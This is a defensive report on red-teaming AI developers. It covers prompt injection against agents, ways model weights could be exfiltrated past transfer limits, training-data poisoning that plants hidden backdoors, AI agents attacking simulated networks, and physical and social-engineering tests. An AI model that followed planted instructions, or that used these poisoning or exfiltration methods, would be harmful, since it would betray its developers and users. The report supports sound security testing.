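**Internal AI tools** include coding assistants and agents that can search documents, run code and send messages. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a body funded by the AI industry whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that an agent becomes riskier when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An outsider might hide an instruction in a web page, and the agent might follow it and send out a private file. For higher-risk uses, he suggests that no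 agent should have all three, though this makes agents less useful.

A developer can start by listing the agents that do have all three. The testers can then put a harmless instruction in a document that one of these agents will read, and see whether the agent sends out a dummy file. If it does, the developer may be unable to fix the model itself, because many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known remedy, as Sinha and colleagues point out. The developer can still take away one of the agent's abilities.

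### How long a copy takes to leave

Model weights are large, which gives defenders time. A model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the time a thief needs to transfer the file.

| Outbound speed | Whole file | Same file compressed to a quarter |
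|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

The last column covers the possibility that a thief compresses the file first, which *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines. The factor of four is only an illustration. A developer should base its limit on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing.

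If the monitoring staff take three days to notice and stop a transfer, a thief copying at 100 megabits a second would have had the whole file two days earlier. At 1 megabit a second, the thief would have only about 32 gigabytes, or 3% of the uncompressed file. The lower limit therefore gives staff enough time to stop the theft, although it doesn't help them detect it.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defence against the most capable states, requires hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data. The limit then holds even if a thief goes undetected or gets around the other defences. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that counting outgoing data is attractive because, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. This guarantee has to cover every way out, including disks carried out by hand,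 which a limit on the network link does not stop.

Answers to customers also have to leave the network, which makes it harder to prevent theft by limiting outbound data. A service that produces 10 million tokens a second, at four bytes each, would need 320 megabits a second of outbound capacity. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have a terabyte of weights in about seven hours. The SL5 standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

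Developers can lower the limit in several ways without cutting customers off. The SL5 standard suggests keeping data-intensive systems inside the protected area so that less data has to cross the boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* relies on the fact that text generally compresses better than weights. In its more radical design, the most capable model sends out only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that every message leaving a model server should match an incoming request, which would stop a compromised server from sending data without a request.

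An exercise can check whether these limits work. Testers should look for a backup link or maintenance connection that the limits don't cover, and find out whether an administrator's account is enough to raise them. They should also send data slowly, since a system that counts each day separately may not detect a transfer spread over two months.

To show that they could steal the weights, testers copy out a marker file instead, because copying the real weights would itself be a leak. The file should have the same size and protection as the weights. It should also contain random data, which doesn't compress, because a compressible file might get under a transfer limit that would have stopped the real weights.

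At the lowest speeds, the exercise may be too short for the whole transfer. A week at 1 megabit a second moves only about 76 gigabytes. The control team can let the testers send that much to a server it controls, then calculate how long the rest would take. But the sample has to be big enough to trigger any alarm based on total volume. Otherwise, the team will record a failure to detect the transfer when a longer one would have set off the alarm.

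### Whether an intruder could corrupt the training

An intruder may want to alter a model without stealing it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish attacks that make a model perform worse from attacks that plant hidden behaviour. Ordinary performance tests have a fair chance of revealing the first kind, but the second is much harder to find because the model may behave normally until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows.

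Banerjee and Aarne break most such attacks into two phases. The intruder first gets into the developer's systems, then uses that access to corrupt the training. An attacker who only plants poisoned text on public websites can skip the first phase. Few people are expert in both phases, so Banerjee and Aarne would run two exercises. In the first, government intelligence teams would try to reach the training data, clusters and development pipelines. In the second, private firms that specialise in machine learning would start with that access and try to corrupt a model.

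The second exercise should take place on a replica consisting of a separate cluster, a copy of the training pipeline and representative checkpoints. An attack on a real training run could damage the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars of computing. In the first round, the attackers get full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds take these advantages away. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to reveal the minimum defences that staff need to detect and block an attack.

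Calder Reach, the invented developer from the scope above, might run three rounds. In the first, the attackers can edit the training data and know how the filters work, and they plant a hidden behaviour that nobody finds. In the second, they can still edit the data but know nothing about the filters, and they succeed again. In the third, they can only submit data through the channel that outside suppliers use, and the defenders catch them. Calder Reach would learn that restricting who can edit the data stopped the attack, and that keeping its filters secret had not been enough. It would then need to repeat the third round with some of its other defences switched off, to see which it could do without.

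If Calder Reach had taken away both the editing rights and the knowledge of the filters after the first round, instead of one at a time, it wouldn't know which change had stopped the attack.

The developer also has to decide what counts as catching an attack. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate how misleading a filter's success rate can be. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, an attacker would need to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. This is still only about three parts in a million of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. A test report should therefore give the percentage of poisoned data that the filter removed, the amount that got through, and whether that data changed the model.

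Banerjee and Aarne also recommend signed records of every checkpoint, so that the developer can tell if someone alters one between training stages. The attackers can test this by changing a checkpoint in the replica. A signature won't help if the data was already poisoned when the developer signed the model, so the developer could pass this test even if the filters don't work.

Using a replica makes all of this safe but less realistic. Banerjee and Aarne say they are not confident that test infrastructure is realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test attacks on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because later stages may remove the planted behaviour. A short run on a small replica can't show whether it would survive. A replica also lacks the hundreds of researchers who change the real pipeline every day, so a suspicious edit may stand out more. Splitting the work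 between two teams makes the test less realistic too, because neither team has to corrupt the training while hiding from the people who guard the network.

### AI agents as the attacking team

AISI's exercise on its own platform used less than £1,000 of computing in total, and one model found the five-step path for less than £150. Staff time was a larger expense. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it produced many false or exaggerated warnings that only the most experienced engineers could sort. It took more staff time than either of the methods in which an agent attacked the running system. A developer that uses agents in place of human testers may therefore shift the work to its own engineers.

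AISI also tests agents in cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded six times out of ten.

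By December, AISI had results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers, so the agents had to find their own way to administrative control of the research network.

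| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time and cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
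| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the run counts for Zero Energy, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the times and costs. At these prices, a dozen attempts with the newer model would cost about $2,000. One attempt costs less than the $1,000 that RAND allowed an OC1 amateur for an entire operation. An amateur can't simply buy this capability, because AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions. But a testing firm with permission to use such a model would spend very little on computing compared with staff.

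Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports AISI's result, reporting that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular ran the tests with OpenAI and sells security testing to AI developers, so its result is less independent than AISI's.

AI agents let a small team try far more routes than its members could follow by hand, and repeat an attack after each repair. Agents are also improving so quickly that a developer that withstood the best ones in spring can't assume it would withstand those available by winter. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

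On a live network, the testers also have to control the agent. In one part of AISI's exercise, a security researcher reviewed and approved every action before the agent took it. This is slower than letting the agent run alone, but it suits a developer whose rules of engagement put some systems off limits.

### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and agents are not penalised for setting off alarms. It also starts with the attacker already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

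Zero Energy resolves only part of that doubt. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI turned off one of Windows' stronger password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, the simulated one had no cloud services or real users. AISI also meant the agents to break into the network's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal systems directly. For these reasons, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the design, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

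Some of the differences favour a real attacker. Company networks accumulate old machines and forgotten accounts, which Zero Energy lacked. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI also regards its results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

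For an AI developer, the largest gap is that neither range resembles the systems that store its weights. The agents in Zero Energy had to take control of a network, which corresponds to the second stage of an exercise and part of the third. They didn't have to find a model among thousands of machines, or move a terabyte through a limited connection while someone watched. A developer should therefore expect a good agent to take control of its outer network eventually, and should devote more of its next exercise to testing the weight store, the limit on outbound data and the night-shift staff.

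## Testing buildings, data centres and staff

Physical and social-engineering tests check whether attackers could get into an AI developer through its doors, deliveries, suppliers or staff, rather than starting on its network. Testers might follow an employee into the office, persuade the help desk to reset a password, or use a researcher's badge to simulate a bribed insider. The developer records how far they get and how long it takes for anyone to challenge or report them.

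### Recent attacks on AI companies and data centres

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging one of the company's offices. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) cites a criminal complaint that describes an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no security camera at the time. OpenAI said the engineer had planted the recorder a few days before the company found it, and that it had no sign he had taken model weights, source code or customer data. These were still allegations when Tucker wrote. If they are true, the engineer's job already gave him access to the building, so a test that only checks whether outsiders can get in would miss someone like him.

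Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and applicants who win remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions a press report that an intern sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though few details are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Known insiders have targeted documents, conversations and training runs, so a test of staff should cover these as well as the weights.

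Some attackers want to do damage. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that in April 2026 a man allegedly firebombed the gate of Sam Altman's house, then smashed the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

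Data centres have become military targets too. On 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the sites supported enemy intelligence work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October, after Russia had struck Ukraine's data centres, Ukrainian drones put three belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex out of action. Guards and fences can't stop a drone. Hired testers can't assess a country's air defences, but they can help a developer find out how quickly it would recover from a strike.

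### What testers try and what the developer measures

| Part of the test | What the testers try | What the developer records | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Walk in behind an employee, reach a research area, leave a harmless device | Minutes before anyone challenges them; days before anyone reports the device | Doors that admit one person per badge; regular searches of meeting rooms |
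| Data centre | Get past reception as a visiting technician and reach the developer's machines | Which barrier stopped them; what equipment they reached; how soon guards came | Escorts, and locked cages around the machines |
| Deliveries and discarded hardware | Add a marked, harmless part to a delivery; follow a marked disk through disposal | Whether the part reaches a working machine; whether the disk leaves with its data intact | Inspection on arrival; destruction on site |
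| Contractors | Use a cleaner's or technician's pass at the wrong time or place | Which doors open; whether the contractor's firm reports it | Passes that work only in set areas and hours |
| Deception of staff | Ask the help desk for a password reset; apply for a job as an invented person | How many people comply, how many report it, and when the first report arrives | Identity checks that the caller can't talk their way around |
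| Bribed or coerced insider | Use a real employee's access, with that employee's agreement | What one person can reach alone; how soon a colleague or an alarm notices | A second person's approval for sensitive actions |

In an office test, how long the testers stay unchallenged matters more than whether they get in. Employees hold doors for each other, so a good team will usually get in eventually, but an intruder stopped after four minutes learns much less than one who spends an afternoon in a meeting room. Testers could copy the OpenAI plot by hiding a device behind a television and counting the days until someone finds it. The device should be unable to record, because the engineer was charged with intercepting speech, or trying to, and testers who recorded conversations could break the same kind of law.

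In a rented data centre, the guards usually work for the landlord, and other tenants' technicians may have reason to use the same corridors. The test should therefore include an intruder who is already inside with another tenant's pass. A developer that owns its data centre has more control over who enters, but it has to hire, vet and supervise everyone itself.

When testers deceive staff, the share of people who comply can be a misleading measure, though developers often concentrate on it. Suppose testers call 100 employees, each with a 2% chance of giving up a password. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Training that halves the individual rate to 1% only lowers this to 63%. A real attacker may need just one password, so the developer should also measure how soon the first employee reports a call and whether the security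 team then warns everyone else.

The control team can test hiring checks by submitting a fake job application. It can invent an applicant, without using a real person's identity, and record whether the interview, the identity check or the delivery of a company laptop exposes the fraud. Someone in recruitment has to know about the test so that the invented applicant doesn't take a job from a real one.

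The simulated insider should be a volunteer with written protection, because their actions will look like theft. They might ask for files unrelated to their work, stay late and copy marked documents. The developer can then learn whether colleagues hesitate to report someone they like. A coerced employee, unlike a bribed one, may want help. The developer can give staff a discreet way to signal that they are being threatened, then check whether the right person responds. Nevo also recommends clear procedures for AI company staff to contact government agencies when they receive threats or notice suspicious activity.

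### How long an outage would last

An office test checks whether testers can gain access to a room, an account or a document. At a data centre, the developer may also want to know how long training or customer services would stop if someone damaged the site.

A developer can measure how long sabotage would interrupt its work without damaging any equipment. The testers first show which equipment they could have reached, for example by photographing the door to a power room without opening it. The engineers then treat that equipment as lost and try to restore the work elsewhere, while someone times them. The outage lasts as long as it takes to notice the damage, find replacement machines and restart. A training run also loses any progress made since the last saved copy that survived.

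Suppose Calder Reach, the imaginary developer from the earlier scope, saves its model every three hours but sends a copy to a second site only once a day. It might lose three hours of training if a machine broke, or a full day if a fire destroyed the building. If it then needed two days to load the copy onto another cluster, it would be about three days behind. But if no other cluster were free for six months, making copies more often would hardly shorten the delay.

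Six months is a realistic outage for a badly damaged site. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that the Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after the strikes. Amazon told customers to move their data to other regions. A developer may not be able to move a large training run, because it needs many AI chips in one place. The News International notes that national rules can require data to stay in the country, so some customers can't move either.

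Preparing for an outage can also make theft easier, because every backup gives a thief another target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires each protected store of weights to stay inside a single building, and transfers too large for the store's outbound limit must travel on encrypted disks. An exercise should therefore cover the courier and the second site as well as the main store.

### What the SL5 standard requires

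The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft dated March 2026. It covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, and developers are meant to add most of the controls in existing high-security frameworks. Its physical requirements adapt the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Any system with network access to protected models or secrets must be in a "Red Zone", a physically hardened area. The table pairs the main requirements with ways a developer could test them.

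| Requirement for a Red Zone | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, without ordinary windows | Look for gaps where pipes and cables pass through |
| Every entrance has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors | Try to get two people through on one person's badge |
| Someone responds to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 if it is in approved containers | Trip a sensor at different hours and time the response |
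| Two authorised people are always present, and everyone else has an escort | See whether an alarm sounds when one leaves, and whether escorts lose sight of visitors |
| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Try to bring in a phone with its battery removed |
| Staff inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards | Put a marked part in a delivery |

The task force lets a developer adopt a subset of the building rules, depending on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and theft of algorithmic insights. A developer worried only about weights and keys may leave its meeting rooms outside the Red Zone, where a hidden recorder could still pick up research secrets.

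The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a background disclosure form modelled on the US government's, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and their references. The developer screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above must also report travel. Employees at the fifth level also face restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only they can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least one of them must take part whenever two people authorise an operation on the weights.

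The task force doubts that private vetting is good enough to stop the most capable states. Private companies can't see government records, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely they can monitor staff. But Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, considers full US government clearance too slow for the AI industry and says many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Government help with private vetting may be a workable compromise. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel vetting among the support agencies can offer AI companies. Red-team exercises can't fully test vetting, because a fake applicant tests only the early checks and no short exercise can imitate someone whom a foreign state recruits after years of good work.

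The standard requires developers to run exfiltration tests, which check whether data can leave, but lets them decide how often. It also requires them to check the security features of a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. It does not add a requirement for testers to try to break into the building. The developer's chief security officer or site manager certifies the building, and the task force lists the value of this self-certification as an open question, which a break-in test by outsiders would help answer.

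According to a researcher's profile from MATS, an AI safety training programme, the task force's team is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. A mock site without real weights could let testers try methods that would be too risky in a working data centre.

### The Iowa courthouse arrests

In 2019, Iowa's state courts hired the security company Coalfire to test their computers and buildings, and two of its testers were jailed. The fullest account is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the testers filed in a lawsuit they later brought. It gives their side, but it cites police video and the sheriff's testimony.

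The contract allowed the testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, to pick locks and enter buildings at night as long as they did no significant damage. The courts didn't want local police to know about the test. The testers carried a letter of authorisation signed by court officials. According to the filing, the rules limited physical attacks to three sites, including the Dallas County Courthouse. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) puts the number at five. Both figures come from the testers' side, so the scope should probably have been clearer.

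On the night of 10 September, the two men found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed and locked it, then got in anyway, set off the alarm on purpose and waited. Police arrived at about 12:31 a.m. and the testers handed over their letter. A sergeant called one of the officials who had signed it, and the official confirmed the job. At 12:54, a deputy told the testers they could go.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later. He told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered their arrest within minutes. They spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools, and their bonds rose from $5,000 to $50,000 each. By the end of October, the charges had been reduced to trespass. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) reports that both men were clear of all charges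 by early 2020. They sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000, according to their lawyer's statement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The court official argued that the state courts had offices there. The settlement ended the lawsuit without a ruling on who could give permission. The testers say it confirms that their work was authorised, but a county may pay just to avoid a trial.

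The letter worked on other occasions. De Mercurio and Wynn say that a state trooper found them in another building, checked their authority and let them carry on. The letter failed when someone with a claim to the building disputed the client's right to sign it. Diaz says that the courts, who were the client, afterwards hired lawyers and distanced themselves from the two men.

### Consent from every owner

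An AI developer that rents its buildings could put its testers in the same position, because other companies control many of the doors, guards and machines.

| Who must consent | To what |
|---|---|
| Office landlord | Entry through the lobby, lifts and loading bay, and any attempt on shared locks |
| Data-centre company | Entry past reception, deception of its staff, and work near other tenants' equipment |
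| Cloud provider | Any attempt on its buildings, systems or employees |
| Guard company | Attempts to get past its guards, and a plan for what happens if they catch someone |
| Contractors and couriers | Use of their names, uniforms, passes or deliveries |

A lawyer should check who owns and who controls each site before anyone signs an authorisation letter. Each letter should give the address, dates, hours, permitted methods and testers' names. A general clause in a cloud contract that allows security testing may cover software but not a visit to the building. If an owner refuses, the developer should leave that site out and say so in the report. It may still be able to test the next layer of defence by giving testers the access a successful break-in would have provided, such as a network connection inside its own cluster.

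Every extra signature means that more people know about the exercise, so the developer should deal with only one senior manager at each company.

### Guards, police and deceived staff

The greatest danger in a physical test is that someone mistakes a tester for a real intruder and uses force. If guards carry weapons, their supervisor should know the test dates and be ready to intervene. Testers should carry nothing that resembles a weapon, and if a guard stops them, they should keep their hands visible and never run. An AI developer shouldn't improvise a mock armed assault, like those staged at nuclear plants, during a secret test. Testing an armed response requires a separate drill that the guards know about and that uses no live ammunition.

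The developer should also tell a senior police officer with authority over the area about the test in advance. This does little to weaken the test, since its main purpose is usually to check the developer's own defences. The Iowa courts kept their test secret from local police, and the sheriff ordered the arrests before speaking to any state employee. Advance notice might not have changed his mind, but it would have revealed the dispute over the building before the testers went in.

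During the attack, each site needs a contact who is awake, can prove the test is genuine and has the power to end it. A second contact should represent the building's owner. Guards should check a tester's letter by ringing a number they already have rather than the one in the letter, because a burglar could carry a forged letter with an accomplice's number. The developer should record whether guards do this.

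Staff also need protection when testers deceive them. A tester can call the help desk posing as a locked-out colleague, without inventing a sick child or a threat of dismissal. Soon after the exercise, the developer should tell the people involved what happened and why, and it should report results by team, without names. It should also promise in advance not to punish anyone the testers deceive. An employee who expects punishment may keep quiet after giving a password to a real attacker, and the security team would then lose its earliest warning.

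## Scoring the exercise and checking the repairs

After an exercise, the developer compares the testers' log with its own records to work out what needs repair. It also has to decide how much confidence a good result justifies, because a few failed attacks are weaker evidence of security than most people expect.

### What to record

Suppose Calder Reach, the invented developer, runs two exercises, and the testers fail to copy out the whole marker file both times.

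| Record | Exercise A | Exercise B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole marker file copied out | No | No |
| Furthest point the testers reached | A second researcher's files | The weight store, with 70% of the file already outside |
| Footholds from the control team | A researcher's laptop and account | None |
| Time until a person recognised the attack | 3 hours | Never |
| Time from then until the testers lost all access | 20 hours | Never; their time ran out |
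| Alarms that nobody acted on | 1 | 14 |
| Weaknesses found but not exploited | 3 | 9 |

These two exercises would get the same pass-or-fail score. In the first, the testers had inside help, but the staff still removed them within a day. In the second, the testers had no help, nobody reacted to them, and they would probably have finished the copy with a little more time.

Time to detection and time to containment need clear definitions. An automatic alert shouldn't count as detection until somebody reads it and recognises an attack. Only the testers can say when containment is complete, because only they know all their ways in. During a theft, both times affect how much data is lost. If the testers send out a one-terabyte file at 100 megabits a second, and the staff take six hours to notice and four more to cut the connection, the testers will have 45% of the file. At 300 megabits a second,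 they would have the whole file after about seven hours, before the staff cut the connection.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), testers list the flags they reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, and any footholds they were given. A failed route shows which defence stopped them. The testers also state how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. In the ECB's example, the exercise imitates a nation state, but an intermediate hacker with existing tools would have succeeded. For an AI developer, this assessment could show that ordinary criminals could exploit a weakness first attributed to OC4 attackers.

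The defenders then go through the testers' timeline and add their own actions. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that they search their logs for the steps they missed as well as those they caught. If the logs don't show a step, the developer needs to record more. If a log captured the step but no alert appeared, someone needs to write a detection rule or connect that log to the monitoring system. If an alert appeared and nobody acted, the team may have too few people or too many false alarms, and buying more monitoring software could make the problem worse.

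The defenders write their report after seeing at least a draft of the testers' report, so they can easily come to believe that they were suspicious all along. The ECB asks them to support their account with evidence such as incident tickets, which are written at the time of the attack and so are better proof of detection than what the defenders recall two months later.

Weaknesses that the testers found but didn't exploit, perhaps because they ran out of time, are harder to score. Gekker and colleagues want red-teaming specifications to say how developers should handle these weaknesses, but they don't propose a rule. One reasonable approach is to record each as "unproven" and have the testers try it openly after the exercise. Until then, the developer should rank it by what it might lead to. The ECB advises testers to consider a weakness's position as well as its technical severity, so a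 weak password on a machine next to the weight store should rank above the same password on a server that only hosts the canteen menu.

### What a clean result proves

If every attack fails, the developer can calculate how high the attackers' true success rate might still be. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence.

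| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five failures in a row therefore don't rule out an attack that works almost half the time, though the true rate may be far lower. Even 20 failures in a row don't rule out a 14% success rate, which is uncomfortably high for a developer that expects repeated attacks. At that rate, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

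These figures are also too favourable, because real exercises break the assumptions behind them. A single team tends to reuse its favourite tools and ideas. If 20 attempts are five versions each of four ideas, they may provide little more information than four attempts, which would not rule out a success rate as high as 53%. Defenders who know roughly when the exercise takes place may be more alert than usual. The developer's systems also change, so a failed attack in March is weaker evidence of how secure the network is in September.

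The most serious problem is that the calculation applies only to attackers like the testers. If the developer is worried about attack by a state but hires a team that can only imitate a criminal gang, more attempts will give a more precise estimate of the gang's chances of success but no estimate of the state's.

AI agents make large numbers of attempts affordable. Help Net Security reported that each successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's range cost $168. At that price, 59 attempts would cost about $10,000. But all 59 would share one model's blind spots, and a newer model or a good human team might succeed on its first attempt. A developer would learn more by dividing the attempts among several models and human teams and reporting each group's results separately.

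A clean result is more convincing if the testers got far enough to test the defences that matter. They did so if, for example, they reached the weight store with the control team's help, tried several ways to copy the file and lost their access each time.

### Replaying the attack

The European Union sets deadlines for the steps that follow a bank's live test. The control team first tells the defenders that the attack was an exercise.

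| Deadline | What has to be finished |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks after the attack ends | The testers' report |
| 10 weeks after the attack ends | The defenders' report, a joint replay and a purple-teaming exercise |
| 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete | A summary of the findings and a repair plan |

In the replay, the two sides go through the attack step by step. The testers explain what they did, and the defenders explain what they saw and why they acted as they did. The defenders can reject a finding, for example because another team is already replacing the machine that the testers broke into, but the ECB expects them to justify the rejection and discuss it with the testers.

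Purple-teaming comes next, while everyone still remembers the details. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) lets the teams try attacks that they couldn't test earlier, work through different choices the attackers might have made, and discuss the planned repairs. An AI developer could use this time to test suspected weaknesses that the exercise didn't confirm, and to let the testers continue from where the defenders stopped them so that they can test the next layer of defence. The ECB warns that defenders may find it hard to start cooperating with people who have just been attacking them, so the control team should make clear that nobody is being judged.

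### Deadlines and the repair plan

Gekker and colleagues suggest, as an example, that developers fix urgent faults within two weeks and high-priority ones within four, but they don't offer evidence for these numbers. EU testers have four weeks to write their report, so an AI developer with a two-week deadline can't wait for the report before it starts on urgent faults. EU testers also update the control team at least weekly during the attack, which would be early enough for the developer to start on these repairs.

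Repairing a fault while the test is still running may reveal the exercise to the defenders or close a route the testers need. But if anyone on the internet can reach the fault, a real intruder could be using it too, so the control team should fix it immediately and give the testers a foothold in its place. If *Closing the AI Security Gap* is right that attackers can now confirm a way to exploit a flaw in about 10 hours, even two weeks is a long time to leave it open. The developer may have to disconnect the machine the same day and use the two weeks for a permanent repair.

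For less urgent faults, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) has the bank put one manager in charge of the whole plan and give each fault an owner and a closing date based on its severity. The plan also includes the cause of each fault, the risk of leaving it open and, where relevant, the risk of the repair. For example, an AI developer's new limit on outgoing data might slow its service to customers.

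A bank may leave a fault unrepaired if it accepts the risk or if the repair would cost far more than it is worth, but the ECB requires it to justify the decision. Allowing such exceptions is sensible because some faults give an attacker nothing useful, but it also gives managers an easy way to avoid expensive repairs. An AI developer should put an expiry date on every such decision, because a fault that was harmless when a machine held test data may become serious once a researcher puts a model checkpoint there.

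### When a repair isn't enough

Gekker and colleagues want specifications to include criteria for when a finding calls for changes to the system's architecture, beyond a repair to one fault. They leave the criteria open. Three signs would probably justify a redesign:

- several findings have the same cause;
- the testers reach the same target by another route after the repair;
- the same kind of fault returns in the next exercise.

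For example, Calder Reach's testers might find a copy of a model in a researcher's personal folder. Deleting it fixes the fault. If the testers find four more copies, the developer probably needs to change its systems so that nobody can move a checkpoint out of the protected store without approval. That would take longer than four weeks, so the plan should include temporary protection and a separate date for the redesign.

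Quick repairs to banks' defences often don't fix underlying weaknesses, such as poor records of what equipment a firm owns, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). The report draws on 13 assessments and counts 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. The Bank's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) and *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) had already drawn attention to basic security. Together, the reports suggest that an industry can run tests for years and keep finding elementary faults, though different firms may have taken part each year, so this doesn't prove that any one firm failed to learn.

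### Retesting and sign-off

The Bank of England advises firms to check both that a repair was made and that it works. The simplest way to check that it works is to repeat the attack, but one failed attempt may mean little. Suppose an AI agent completed the original attack in three of ten attempts. If the repair did nothing, a single new attempt would still fail 70% of the time. Nine failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹), so they would be reasonable evidence that the repair had some effect.

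The testers should also vary the attack, because a detection rule may recognise the exact program they used the first time and miss a slightly altered copy. If the rule catches the original ten times but never catches the altered version, it can detect the testers' program but may miss a real attacker's.

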